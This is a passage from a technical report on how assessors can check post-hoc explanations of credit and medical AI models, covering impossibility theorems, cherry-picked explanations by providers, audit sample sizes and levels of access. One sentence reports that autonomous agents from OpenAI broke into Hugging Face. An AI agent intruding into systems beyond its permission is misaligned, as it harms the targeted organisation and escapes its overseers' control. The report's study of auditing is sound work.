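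*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse one test set many times. In outline, the developer can access the test data only through a program. The program reports the training result if it roughly matches the test result, and otherwise reports the test result with random noise added. The developer learns when the model is overfitted but little about individual test cases. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* develops procedures for smaller test sets, with medical devices in mind. An assessor could apply the principle without the mathematics by telling the provider only whether the model passed.

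### Registering expectations, logging failures and holding tests back

A provider can protect its evidence by depositing its expectations with the validator before it trains the model. The record should cover everything the provider could otherwise adjust later, including the tolerance for violations and the random seeds. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also calls for explicit, reproducible specifications. Selective reporting is hard to detect afterwards because explanations often vary more between random seeds than between an honest and a selective provider.

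A provider can change a registered expectation. If repayment records show that low earners in a guarantee scheme really are safer, the provider should add a new expectation, keep the old one on file with the reason for the change, and test the new one on data that was not used to form it.

A log of failed checks shows the assessor how many versions came before the final one, which the final submission leaves out. It should list every version trained, the checks each one failed, the diagnosis and the remedy. One failure with a confirmed cause and a matching repair is more reassuring than nine failures followed by an unexplained pass, which should not reassure the assessor even if the final plots are identical. However, the provider keeps the log and can leave out experiments it regards as informal. Software that records each training run automatically makes omissions harder.

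Held-back tests depend less on the provider's honesty. The US FDA's draft guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which is not binding, proposes something similar for test data. Under the proposal, as summarised in FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox*, manufacturers should keep test data separate, not use it in development, and have a process that prevents unauthorised access. An assessor can hold back reasonableness checks in the same way. For the default-risk model, the validator might keep a list of 20 groups and a grid with steps of 0.01 secret, and run the checks that use them only after the lender has frozen the model.

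If the model fails a held-back test, the validator must decide how much to tell the lender. Disclosing that predicted risk falls for low earners at a debt ratio of 0.60 makes the repair easy, but the test can't be reused because the lender could fix only that spot. The validator can keep the test usable by saying only that the model failed, but then the lender has to search for the fault. Holding back two sets of checks avoids this problem, because the validator can disclose the details of one and save the other for the retest.

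## What an explanation can establish about a complex model

Even when a provider registers its expectations and reports every result honestly, the assessor still has to know what they can conclude from a correct explanation. Günther and colleagues ask which models the assessor can rule out. Their framework, revised in November 2026, covers tabular data and assumes that the provider computes each explanation exactly.

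### Which models remain possible

Let F be the class of all models that the assessor thinks the provider could have built, for example all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The assessor learns that the model f gives applicant x<sub>0</sub> the output f(x<sub>0</sub>), and then receives an explanation. Two sets of models matter:

- F<sub>predict</sub> contains every model g in F with g(x<sub>0</sub>) = f(x<sub>0</sub>);
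- F<sub>explain</sub> contains those models in F<sub>predict</sub> for which the same explanation is also correct.

An explanation that merely repeats the model's output is trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model.

An explanation that rules out only a few models is not enough to show that a model is reasonable. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero for almost every applicant. If the slope is zero at a debt ratio of 0.6, an assessor can rule out trees that split at exactly 0.6, but not nearly identical trees that split at 0.6000001.

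Günther and colleagues therefore draw some other applicants at random and compare the combinations of outputs that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that it rules out some of these combinations, so that F<sub>explain</sub> allows fewer than F<sub>predict</sub>. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

What an explanation can establish about a model depends on what the assessor already knows. For example, if the assessor knows that the model is a straight line, an explanation that gives its slope is informative unless the assessor already knew the slope.

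### Linear and almost linear models

Suppose a model has one input, the debt ratio, and gives a risk of 0.25 at a ratio of 0.5. If the assessor knows that the model is a straight line and the explanation gives a slope of 0.40, the model must be risk = 0.05 + 0.40 × debt ratio. The assessor can then calculate the output for every other applicant. The same is true of a linear model with 20 inputs if the explanation gives a slope for each one.

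Now suppose the assessor knows only that the model stays within 0.002 of some straight line. No lender would care about a difference that small. Yet both of these models qualify (with angles in radians):

risk = 0.05 + 0.40 × debt ratio + 0.001 × sin(1000 × (debt ratio − 0.5))

risk = 0.05 + 0.40 × debt ratio − 0.001 × sin(1000 × (debt ratio − 0.5))

Both models predict a risk of 0.25 at a debt ratio of 0.5, and their predictions never differ by more than 0.002. But the first model's slope there is 1.40, and the second's is −0.60. An assessor who received the second slope would think that more debt lowers the predicted risk, although the predicted risk rises by about 0.04 as the ratio increases from 0.5 to 0.6.

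The slope is not just misleading here. It rules out no combination of outputs at all, as Günther and colleagues prove by building a suitable model. Let f be the real model, g any other model in the class with the same output at x<sub>0</sub>, and ε the permitted distance from a straight line. For any sample of other applicants, build a new model h as follows:

1. Choose a distance δ smaller than the distance from x<sub>0</sub> to the nearest sampled applicant.
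2. Within δ/2 of x<sub>0</sub>, let h equal f, so that it has the output and slope that the provider reported.
3. Beyond δ, let h equal g, so that it gives every sampled applicant the same output as g.
4. In between, join the two pieces smoothly.

It remains to check that h stays within ε of a straight line. The model g does, so call its line ℓ. Because f(x<sub>0</sub>) = g(x<sub>0</sub>), any point x near x<sub>0</sub> satisfies

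|f(x) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x<sub>0</sub>)| + |g(x<sub>0</sub>) − g(x)| + |g(x) − ℓ(x)|

The last term is below ε by some margin. The other two shrink towards zero as x approaches x<sub>0</sub>, because f and g are continuous, so their sum is smaller than that margin if δ is small enough. The join can stay within the limit too. So h belongs to the class, has the reported slope and agrees with g on the whole sample. Since g could be any model that fits the prediction, the assessor learns nothing from the slope about the sampled applicants.

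### Results for the common methods

The same construction works for differentiable functions, even those with a limit on how steep they can be, because the slope can still change arbitrarily fast. It fails if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope at x<sub>0</sub> is s and changes by at most β per unit of input. Then raising the input by t changes the output by at least s × t − β × t²/2. If s = 0.40 and β = 8, the assessor can be sure that raising the debt ratio by less than 0.1 raises the predicted risk.

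A contrived model can also produce given SHAP values, even though these use outputs far from the applicant. Interventional SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one value with x<sub>0</sub>. If all inputs are continuous, a random applicant has zero probability of sharing, say, a debt ratio of exactly 0.6. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore use a tiny branch for each sampled applicant to give them any output, without changing the outputs for inputs that share a value with x<sub>0</sub>. One more branch elsewhere restores the average output.

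A limit on depth removes this freedom. Suppose a tree has a single split, on the debt ratio, and gives a risk of 0.1 at a ratio of 0.2 and 0.3 at a ratio of 0.6. The split could be anywhere between those two ratios. If ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the SHAP value at 0.6 is 0.10, the average output must be 0.20. That is only possible if the split is at 0.5, so the assessor now knows the whole model.

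SHAP is also uninformative for additive models whose curves may have any number of steps, even though each SHAP value in an additive model is exactly the height of that input's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average. The value describes only one point on the curve, and the curve may jump right next to that point. An assessor who can see the entire curve doesn't need the SHAP value.

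| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (slopes) | Any differentiable function, even with limited steepness | Slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or steepness has one and the provider reports the counterfactual's score |
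| Anchor with 100% precision | – | The model is a tree of any depth |
| Closest counterfactual | – | The model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

An anchor with 96 percent precision has exceptions in 4 percent of the cases it covers, and in a deep tree those exceptions can lie around any sampled applicants. An anchor with 100 percent precision has no exceptions, but sampling cannot establish that figure, so the provider needs a proof. Many counterfactual programs look for the smallest change to a single input that would change the decision. Even a perfect search of this kind is uninformative, because it varies one input at a time and leaves combinations of changes unchecked.

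### What a file of cases adds

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so they still apply if a provider submits 600. A flexible enough model can satisfy all 600 by adjusting its behavior only in tiny regions, and can do anything elsewhere. Overlapping anchors are an exception. If a broad rule and a narrower one inside it fail for the same share of all applicants, the broad rule practically never fails outside the narrower one.

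The theorem concerns what an assessor can rule out with certainty. An assessor can still draw statistical conclusions, which Günther and colleagues leave to future research. If the slope for debt is positive for all 600 randomly chosen applicants, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that it is positive for at least 99.5 percent of the population, however complex the model is.

But that conclusion covers only slopes, which miss jumps such as the dip in the default-risk model. Even 600,000 slopes from that model would all be positive and correct. Comparing the model's outputs at two debt ratios would reveal the dip, but that tests the model directly and doesn't require a post-hoc explanation.

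### Questions that attributions cannot answer

An assessor often has a specific question, such as whether more debt would raise this applicant's predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether anyone can answer such questions from attributions alone. It treats the problem as a hypothesis test, where specificity is the guaranteed probability of a correct answer if the output rises, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of a correct answer if it falls. The two add up to 1 for someone who ignores the attributions and either flips a coin (0.5 on both) or always answers "rises" (specificity of 1, sensitivity of 0).

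The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The attributions must add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the background data. And if the model is a sum of one curve per input, each attribution must depend only on that input's curve. For such methods and a moderately rich class of models,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule for reading the attributions can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

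When a model's only input is the debt ratio, the SHAP value at 0.5 is the output there minus the average output. Raising or lowering the curve at distant debt ratios changes that average, so the SHAP value can be made any size whether the curve rises or falls near 0.5. The SHAP value alone therefore can't establish the curve's direction there. This argument only requires the class of models to include curves made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can easily produce.

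Such models need not be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered models of the form ax<sup>n</sup> − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable background data, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between 25 and 50 percent of these models.

They then tested trained networks on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. They trained ten networks per data set and picked 20 cases per network. In each case, they moved one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and compared the change in output with what a user would have concluded from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

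So even ordinary training can produce networks for which SHAP is a poor guide to small changes. The experiments did not include boosted trees, which many lenders use. The questions also concerned small changes to an input, whereas SHAP compares an applicant with cases that may be very different. A provider could fairly reply that SHAP was the wrong tool for these questions, but then the provider could not use SHAP to show that a higher debt ratio would raise the risk, as submissions commonly do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it, about 20,000 in one of their examples.

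Reporting only the order of the features does not avoid these difficulties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from equally good models that order the features differently. Suppose a bank's model relies mainly on income, and an equally accurate refit relies mainly on a closely correlated measure of savings. A ranking that orders both inputs faithfully has to change from one model to the other. A ranking that stays the same is either wrong for one of the models or leaves the two inputs unranked.

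### An error somewhere nearby

When an explanation conflicts with a sound expectation, something is wrong, but the decision that the provider explained may still be correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove this for people who want to contest a decision using counterfactuals, LIME or anchors. They assume that the person's intuition about how the model should behave is correct. Even then, a conflict establishes only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's own data.

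In the default-risk example, a low earner refused a loan at a debt ratio of 0.55 would get it at 0.60. The applicant is right to object that more debt should not help, but the faulty decision is the approval at 0.60. The refusal at 0.55 follows from the sound part of the formula, so finding the bank's mistake gives the applicant no grounds to contest the refusal.

A LIME weight with the wrong sign proves less, because the error it reveals may affect a predicted probability without changing anyone's decision. It proves there is an error only if the mean squared error of LIME's formula is smaller than the variance the formula attributes to that input. For the low earner at 0.60, the line fitted in the narrowest neighbourhood accounts for 57 percent of the variation and misses 43 percent, so the wrong sign does prove an error.

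This evidence is more useful to an assessor than to the applicant, because an error anywhere in the intended range counts against the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise argues that justifying a model for a whole population may require different information than helping one person understand a decision. But most models make errors somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so the assessor must still find out how large the error is and how many people it affects.

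Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: incorrect data about the person, relevant facts that the model did not use, and disagreement among equally good models. An assessor can also use disagreement among models. Suppose a provider trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse. Either the 30 or the 70 must be wrong, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant. A SHAP explanation of the submitted model would not include this figure.

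### Whether trained models are that bad

The theorems of Günther and colleagues, like the main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, concern worst cases within a class. A training algorithm fits data, often with a penalty for complexity, rather than picking the worst case, and a tree cannot have more leaves than there are training records. An assessor who considers a spike right next to an explained applicant very unlikely learns something from the explanation, even if it is uninformative in the theorems' sense.

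The likelihood of such faults has to be measured, and the evidence on tree models is not reassuring. In published tree ensembles, Chandra and colleagues found dips and spikes that nobody had put there deliberately. A provider who argues that trained models are well behaved should show that this is true of the type of model submitted.

The SHAP theorem also assumes continuous inputs. If home ownership is an input, perhaps half of all applicants have the same value as the applicant whose decision is being explained. The model's outputs for those applicants then contribute to the SHAP values, and the proof as written no longer holds. Conversely, strong correlation can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. If two inputs are always equal in real data, changing the model's outputs for cases where they differ will change the SHAP values without affecting any real applicant.

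The positive results are weak too. An explanation counts as informative if it restricts the outputs even slightly. For example, an ensemble of 500 trees, each with a depth of six, is equivalent to one tree with a depth of at most 3,000, so the theorem for limited depth applies and SHAP is formally informative. But the proof requires a sample large enough to occupy every leaf, and a tree that deep can have 2<sup>3000</sup> leaves. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not measure how much information an explanation contains, and they treat informativeness as a minimum requirement.

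### Facts that make explanations informative

A provider can strengthen an explanation by also submitting a fact that limits how the model can behave elsewhere. For the default-risk model, the provider could disclose that the formula changes only at an income of 20,000 euros and at debt ratios of 0.6 and 0.7, and that the output is linear within each of the six resulting regions. With that information, the output and slopes for one applicant from each region would determine the entire model, including the dip, even though 600,000 slopes could not do so without it.

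Few real models are this simple, and a large tree ensemble divides the inputs into far too many regions to list. The provider can easily supply a depth limit, because it sets the limit before training and the assessor can check it in the finished trees. But an assessor doesn't need SHAP to read a tree with eight leaves, and a depth limit constrains a large ensemble too loosely to help much.

Limits on the rate of change are more useful for neural networks, because a provider can design a network whose output never changes faster than a chosen rate. Suppose changing the debt ratio by 0.01 never moves the predicted risk by more than 0.005. If a counterfactual has a risk of 0.25 and the lender approves up to 0.30, every applicant who differs from the counterfactual only in debt ratio, by at most 0.10, would also get the loan. Drawing similar conclusions about slopes requires a limit on how fast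 the slopes change. Networks built from straight-line pieces have no such limit, because their slopes jump where the pieces meet. Tree ensembles have no limit even on steepness, because their outputs jump.

A provider can show that the slope is stable around the applicant being explained instead of limiting the whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that a slope is informative if the provider also states a radius within which the slope changes at no more than a given rate. The usual stability tests do not establish this because they compare a limited number of nearby inputs, while the theorem requires this limit on the rate of change to hold at every point within the radius.

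Robustness proofs can support counterfactuals and anchors. If a solver proves that every input within a certain distance of the applicant's gets the same decision, the assessor knows the outcome for that whole region. Such proofs are practical for many tree models but harder for neural networks. When a proof is available, it often matters more than the explanation that comes with it. For example, once a provider has proved that predicted risk never falls as debt rises, the assessor does not need SHAP values to check the direction of debt's effect.

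### Interpretable models or tested approximations

If explanations need so much supporting structure, a provider could build that structure into the model from the start. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that providers should do this for high-stakes uses. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which those are.

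An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs well but misidentify the inputs the model uses. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can imitate a tool that doesn't. Rudin would rather call such results "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

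Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. A model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If 1 percent of entries contain a typing error, about 73 percent of people assessed with 130 inputs will have at least one error in their data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data.

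The argument about fidelity is strongest against methods such as LIME that replace the model with a simpler formula. It does not apply to response curves, which consist of the model's own outputs, or to exactly computed SHAP values. The weakness of those SHAP values is that they often measure something other than what the assessor wants to know. The claim about accuracy has exceptions. Monotonicity constraints, a light form of interpretability in Rudin's sense, reduced accuracy only slightly in Koklev's credit models but a great deal in Kumar's earthquake model.

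Oh accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations that researchers must test, but replies that science regularly gains understanding from simplified models that are not strictly true. Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who applied explanation methods to models trained on images of pancreas tissue. The results pointed to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances and found that islets were closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

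The conclusion about fat cells rests on the measured distances, so it would hold even if the explanations had misrepresented the models. An assessor can do the same by using a SHAP plot to notice that a few low earners look odd and then drawing their response curves. This reasoning does not support a submission that ends with the SHAP plot. Oh limits the argument to scientific models that researchers can inspect, and concedes that the paper does not turn its limits into measurable criteria. An assessor needs such criteria to accept or reject a model.

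Oh also compares accepting an interpretable model, which only approximates the world, to accepting an explanation, which only approximates a model. The comparison is reasonable for a scientist, who studies the world. For an assessor, the two differ in an important way, because an interpretable model makes the decisions itself and its errors are in the formula under review. When an explanation is wrong, the complex model keeps making decisions that the assessor has not understood.

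Much of the dispute is therefore about how much accuracy the complex model adds, which an assessor can measure by comparing it with a simpler challenger model. If the two predict about equally well, the assessor has little reason to accept the weaker evidence for the complex one. The assessor may have to insist on this comparison because, as Rudin notes, a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a simple published formula works just as well.

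## Verifying explanations supplied by the provider

Günther and colleagues assume that the provider computes every explanation exactly. An assessor cannot be sure of this, because the provider usually chooses the method, runs the software and wants the model to pass.

### Cooperative and adversarial settings

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing. For example, developers debugging their own model want to find its faults, and a company building a tool to detect skin cancer wants doctors to understand it. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may be looking for grounds to contest the decision, while the bank would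 prefer an explanation that gives none.

In a conformity assessment, the provider's interests only partly align with the assessor's. The dip in the default-risk model costs the lender money, so the lender has as much reason to find it as the assessor does. The lender has less reason to look for a postcode effect that raises its profits at the expense of an ethnic minority. A vendor that sells credit scores has less incentive than a lender to find errors, because its customers bear the losses on bad loans. Every provider also faces delay and expense if a check fails.

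These interests matter because one output can have many defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has no unique true reason for a decision, so every explanation method depends on choices. A developer can learn from comparing the explanations that different choices produce, but a provider that wants to pass can submit the most favourable one without saying anything false. In the default-risk model, for example, the low earner inside the dip passes or fails the SHAP check depending on the reference applicant's debt ratio, and a lender could defend several reference applicants as typical of its customers.

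Bordt and colleagues used standard software and mostly public data to demonstrate how much room these choices leave.

| Provider's choice | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| Method | For one person in US census data, SHAP gave age a large share in an income prediction, while a counterfactual method gave capital gains the largest share |
| Settings | A counterfactual method could produce more than 100 different explanations for each applicant in the German Credit data |
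| Background data | In an artificial example with two groups, switching the background from one group to everybody moved almost the whole SHAP attribution from one feature to another |
| Model | A linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions about diabetes patients, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each |

Explanation methods can disagree even when the provider is honest, so an assessor can't treat an unusual choice as a sign of bad faith. The choice of model is especially hard to challenge, because if two models predict equally well, the assessor has no obvious argument that the provider should have submitted the other one.

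A plausible explanation is weak evidence even when the provider has not cherry-picked it. On breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found that SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 percent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels, which had 36 percent accuracy. Researchers have also shown that a provider can produce acceptable-looking explanations for an unacceptable model.

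This criticism concerns local explanations. Response curves leave the provider fewer choices, but it still picks the grid and the groups.

### The BSI's warning and a legal analysis

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reached a more cautious version of the same conclusion in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025). It accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but questions whether post-hoc methods can be used securely and reliably in assessment procedures or to support digital consumer protection. According to a summary by the industry association Silicon Saxony (2025), the problems include that different methods disagree and that explanations can be manipulated.

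The BSI wrote the paper for specialists who already know these methods. One stated aim is to alert experts on the committees working out how to apply the AI Act in practice. The paper does not bind them, but they still have time to take the warning into account because the harmonised standards are unfinished.

Post-hoc explanations may be legally insufficient even when nobody has manipulated them. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examine whether the results of these methods can satisfy the legal definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They find the methods useful in many cases but conclude that an organisation cannot rely on them alone to guarantee fair outcomes.

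A correct explanation can fail to reveal indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Suppose a credit model does not use ethnic origin, and a correct SHAP calculation gives ethnic origin an attribution of zero. The lender might still approve 70 percent of applicants from one ethnic group and 50 percent from another, because income and postcode differ between the groups. The lender has to count approvals by group to find this difference, and it cannot use attributions to justify it.

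### Checking a file of explained cases

An assessor who distrusts the provider could try to check the explanations against the model's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this takes if the auditor sees only:

- n cases drawn at random from the population;
- the model's decision in each case;
- the provider's explanation of each decision.

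The auditor can't choose the cases or query the model further. A consumer organisation that collects decision letters from loan applicants would be in this position.

Each explanation consists of a region R<sub>x</sub> around the case x and a simple rule g<sub>x</sub> that should reproduce the model's decisions inside the region. For an anchor, the region is a box, and the rule is that every case in it gets the same decision. For a slope or a LIME explanation, the region is a small neighbourhood, and the rule is a linear formula. SHAP does not fit this framework, because it is unclear which region and rule a SHAP value stands for.

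The auditor tests whether the rules agree with the model f. The local error of one explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

L(x) = P[ g<sub>x</sub>(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R<sub>x</sub> ]

The auditor then chooses a limit γ, such as 10 percent, and estimates how many explanations reach or exceed it:

L<sub>γ</sub> = P[ L(x) ≥ γ ]

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this share to an average error, which could be the same whether a few explanations are terrible or many are mediocre.

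In the default-risk example, the anchor "debt ratio at most 0.62" explains an approval, and the lender refuses about 4 percent of the applicants the anchor covers. The auditor can easily check this rate by looking up other applicants with such debt ratios, who make up 62 percent of the file. The anchor would pass an audit that allows up to 10 percent refusals, even though the approval it explains is a mistake. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a successful audit as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

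### Why the number of cases explodes

The amount of data an audit needs depends mainly on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region covered by an explanation. If a file contains nobody else from an explanation's region, it contains no evidence about that explanation.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditing procedure splits the file in two. It takes explanations from one part and looks in the other part for people who fall inside their regions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs no more than this number of cases:

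n = 1/ε<sub>2</sub>² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε<sub>1</sub>²)

Here ε<sub>1</sub> is the leeway around the limit, and ε<sub>2</sub> is the acceptable error in the estimated share. With γ = 0.1 and ε<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, for example, an explanation with a local error between 8 and 12 percent may be counted as either within the limit or over it.

They also prove that no cleverer procedure can avoid the problem in general. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances, and let c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> be fixed constants. For every auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

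n ≤ c<sub>0</sub> / (ε × λ<sup>1 − c<sub>1</sub>ε</sup>)

For small tolerances, both bounds therefore grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Combining a few people from each of many regions does not help the auditor, even though the file contains thousands of explanations. The proof shows this using pairs of situations that look the same until the auditor has seen enough people in a single region.

Each additional input tends to leave fewer people in each region. Suppose a region covers half the range of every input, and the inputs are independent and evenly spread. With two inputs, a quarter of all applicants fall inside the region. With 20 inputs, about one in a million does. Measuring one explanation's local error to within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, requires up to 4,600 people inside its region. The next table shows how large the whole file must be for that many people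 to fall inside the region. Its last column applies the full formula from the proof, with γ = 0.1, ε<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, ε<sub>2</sub> = 0.05 and 95 percent confidence.

| Inputs | Applicants inside each region | Cases needed to check one explanation | Cases that guarantee an accurate audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 18,000 | 1.3 million |
| 5 | 3.1% | 150,000 | 9.1 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.7 million | 290 million |
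| 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8 billion | 290 billion |

Real inputs are correlated, so in practice regions hold more people than this, and a good audit may need fewer cases than the guarantee requires. But many credit models have 20 or more inputs, and no lender has billions of applicants.

The provider can't always solve this by using larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which all cases lie on three nested spheres of almost equal size. The model gives one decision on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite decision on the middle one. In a large region, the spheres curve too much for any linear rule to separate the decisions. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either gets at least one in six decisions in its region wrong or has a region containing at most 3<sup>1−d</sup> of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that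 is one person in 1.2 billion. The example is artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of image models to have tiny regions too.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never verify explanations in this way, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. With query access alone, an assessor can generate 4,600 inputs inside each region instead of waiting for real applicants to fall into it, so checking 300 explanations takes about 1.4 million model runs, however small the regions are. However, most of these inputs may describe people who don't exist, so the result shows how the model behaves in the region but not how many real applicants an error affects.

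### What each level of access allows

| Assessor has | Assessor can recompute |
|---|---|
| The provider's report | Totals, such as whether the attributions and the baseline add up to the output |
| Query access | Response curves, LIME, counterfactuals, deletion tests, and SHAP with the assessor's own background data |
| Query access and the provider's data | The provider's SHAP values, accuracy by group, and the number of training records behind a pattern |
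| The model with its parameters, and the data | Slopes and TreeSHAP from the model itself, and formal proofs about every input |

With only a report, the assessor can find contradictions but cannot confirm that any figure came from the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that query access makes the provider's explanations redundant, because the assessor can test the model's decisions directly. This is mostly right for the default-risk model, where a few queries at different debt ratios reveal the dip. The explanations still have some use as claims to test, since a wrong one gives the assessor a reason to examine the rest of the submission more closely.

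*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls query access "black-box", access to a model's parameters "white-box", and access to training data, documentation and other material around the model "outside-the-box". Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body gets the data before the parameters. The European Commission's text limits data access to what the notified body needs for its task and allows it to take place remotely. This access is enough to discover that the dip is based on only 17 records. A credit model assessed under internal control needs no such outside check before launch.

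Auditors without legal powers depend on what the company allows. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that they typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation. In one recent case, autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

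How much access an assessor needs depends on the question they want to answer. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit other models. When a probe estimated the difference between two groups' average predictions, more queries reduced its error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough, while access to the audited model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An assessor who wants to compare approval rates should therefore ask to run more queries before asking for access to internal layers.

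The results were very different when the probes had to detect falsified answers. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the probability that a probe rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. With only the model's yes-or-no decisions, this probability stayed at about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Access to the model's numerical score raised it by 0.08 on average, and access to all the internal layers added about 0.11 more. The audited models were small networks with five inputs, and better detection methods may exist. Still, an assessor who receives only decisions should look for an independent way to confirm them.

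### Choosing the cases and hiding them

The simplest remedy is for the assessor to choose the cases, the background data and the random seeds. In the default-risk model, using low earners as the background data would expose the dip. This requires little extra work from the provider. But an assessor who doesn't suspect a problem among low earners may not choose that background, and the provider can still see which cases the assessor is interested in.

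Companies have exploited knowledge of how regulators check them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner library and Meta didn't have to check all its advertisements.

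Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of approval rates with 400 cases, divided equally between two groups, two false answers can hide a gap one percentage point above the limit. If the assessor secretly knows the true answers to 20 of the 400, perhaps from applications made as an ordinary customer, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − 2/400)<sup>20</sup>, or about 10 percent. If the provider had to falsify 40 answers, the chance would be 88 percent.

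Their protocol therefore requires the provider to answer a much larger set of cases and uses encryption to hide which answers the auditor reads. A cheating provider must then falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. The protocol needs no change to the model, but the regulator must be able to impose it. It also addresses only false answers, so it would not detect a provider that answers honestly but chooses a flattering explanation method.

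### Fixed protocols and independent recomputation

A regulator or standards body could limit the provider's choice of explanation, and make submissions easier to compare, by prescribing the method, the background data, the grid and the number of runs. The prescribed settings would be hard to justify, because Bordt and colleagues find no uniquely reasonable defaults for many of them. A provider could also use a published protocol to select, from several equally accurate models, the one that looks best under it. The assessor should therefore vary at least some settings without notice.

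Independent recomputation catches calculation errors and invented figures. The assessor needs the same model version, background data and seed to reproduce a SHAP value exactly. Without them, even a correctly performed rerun can rank a different feature first. The provider and the assessor should agree on an acceptable difference between their results before either runs the calculation. An exact match confirms the arithmetic, but the assessor has to change the settings to find out whether the conclusion depends on them.

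Recomputing explanations on the provider's own data can also repeat the gaps in that data. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, asks in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) for access to independent, well-documented data sets when its members need additional tests. Such data could include patients the manufacturer left out.

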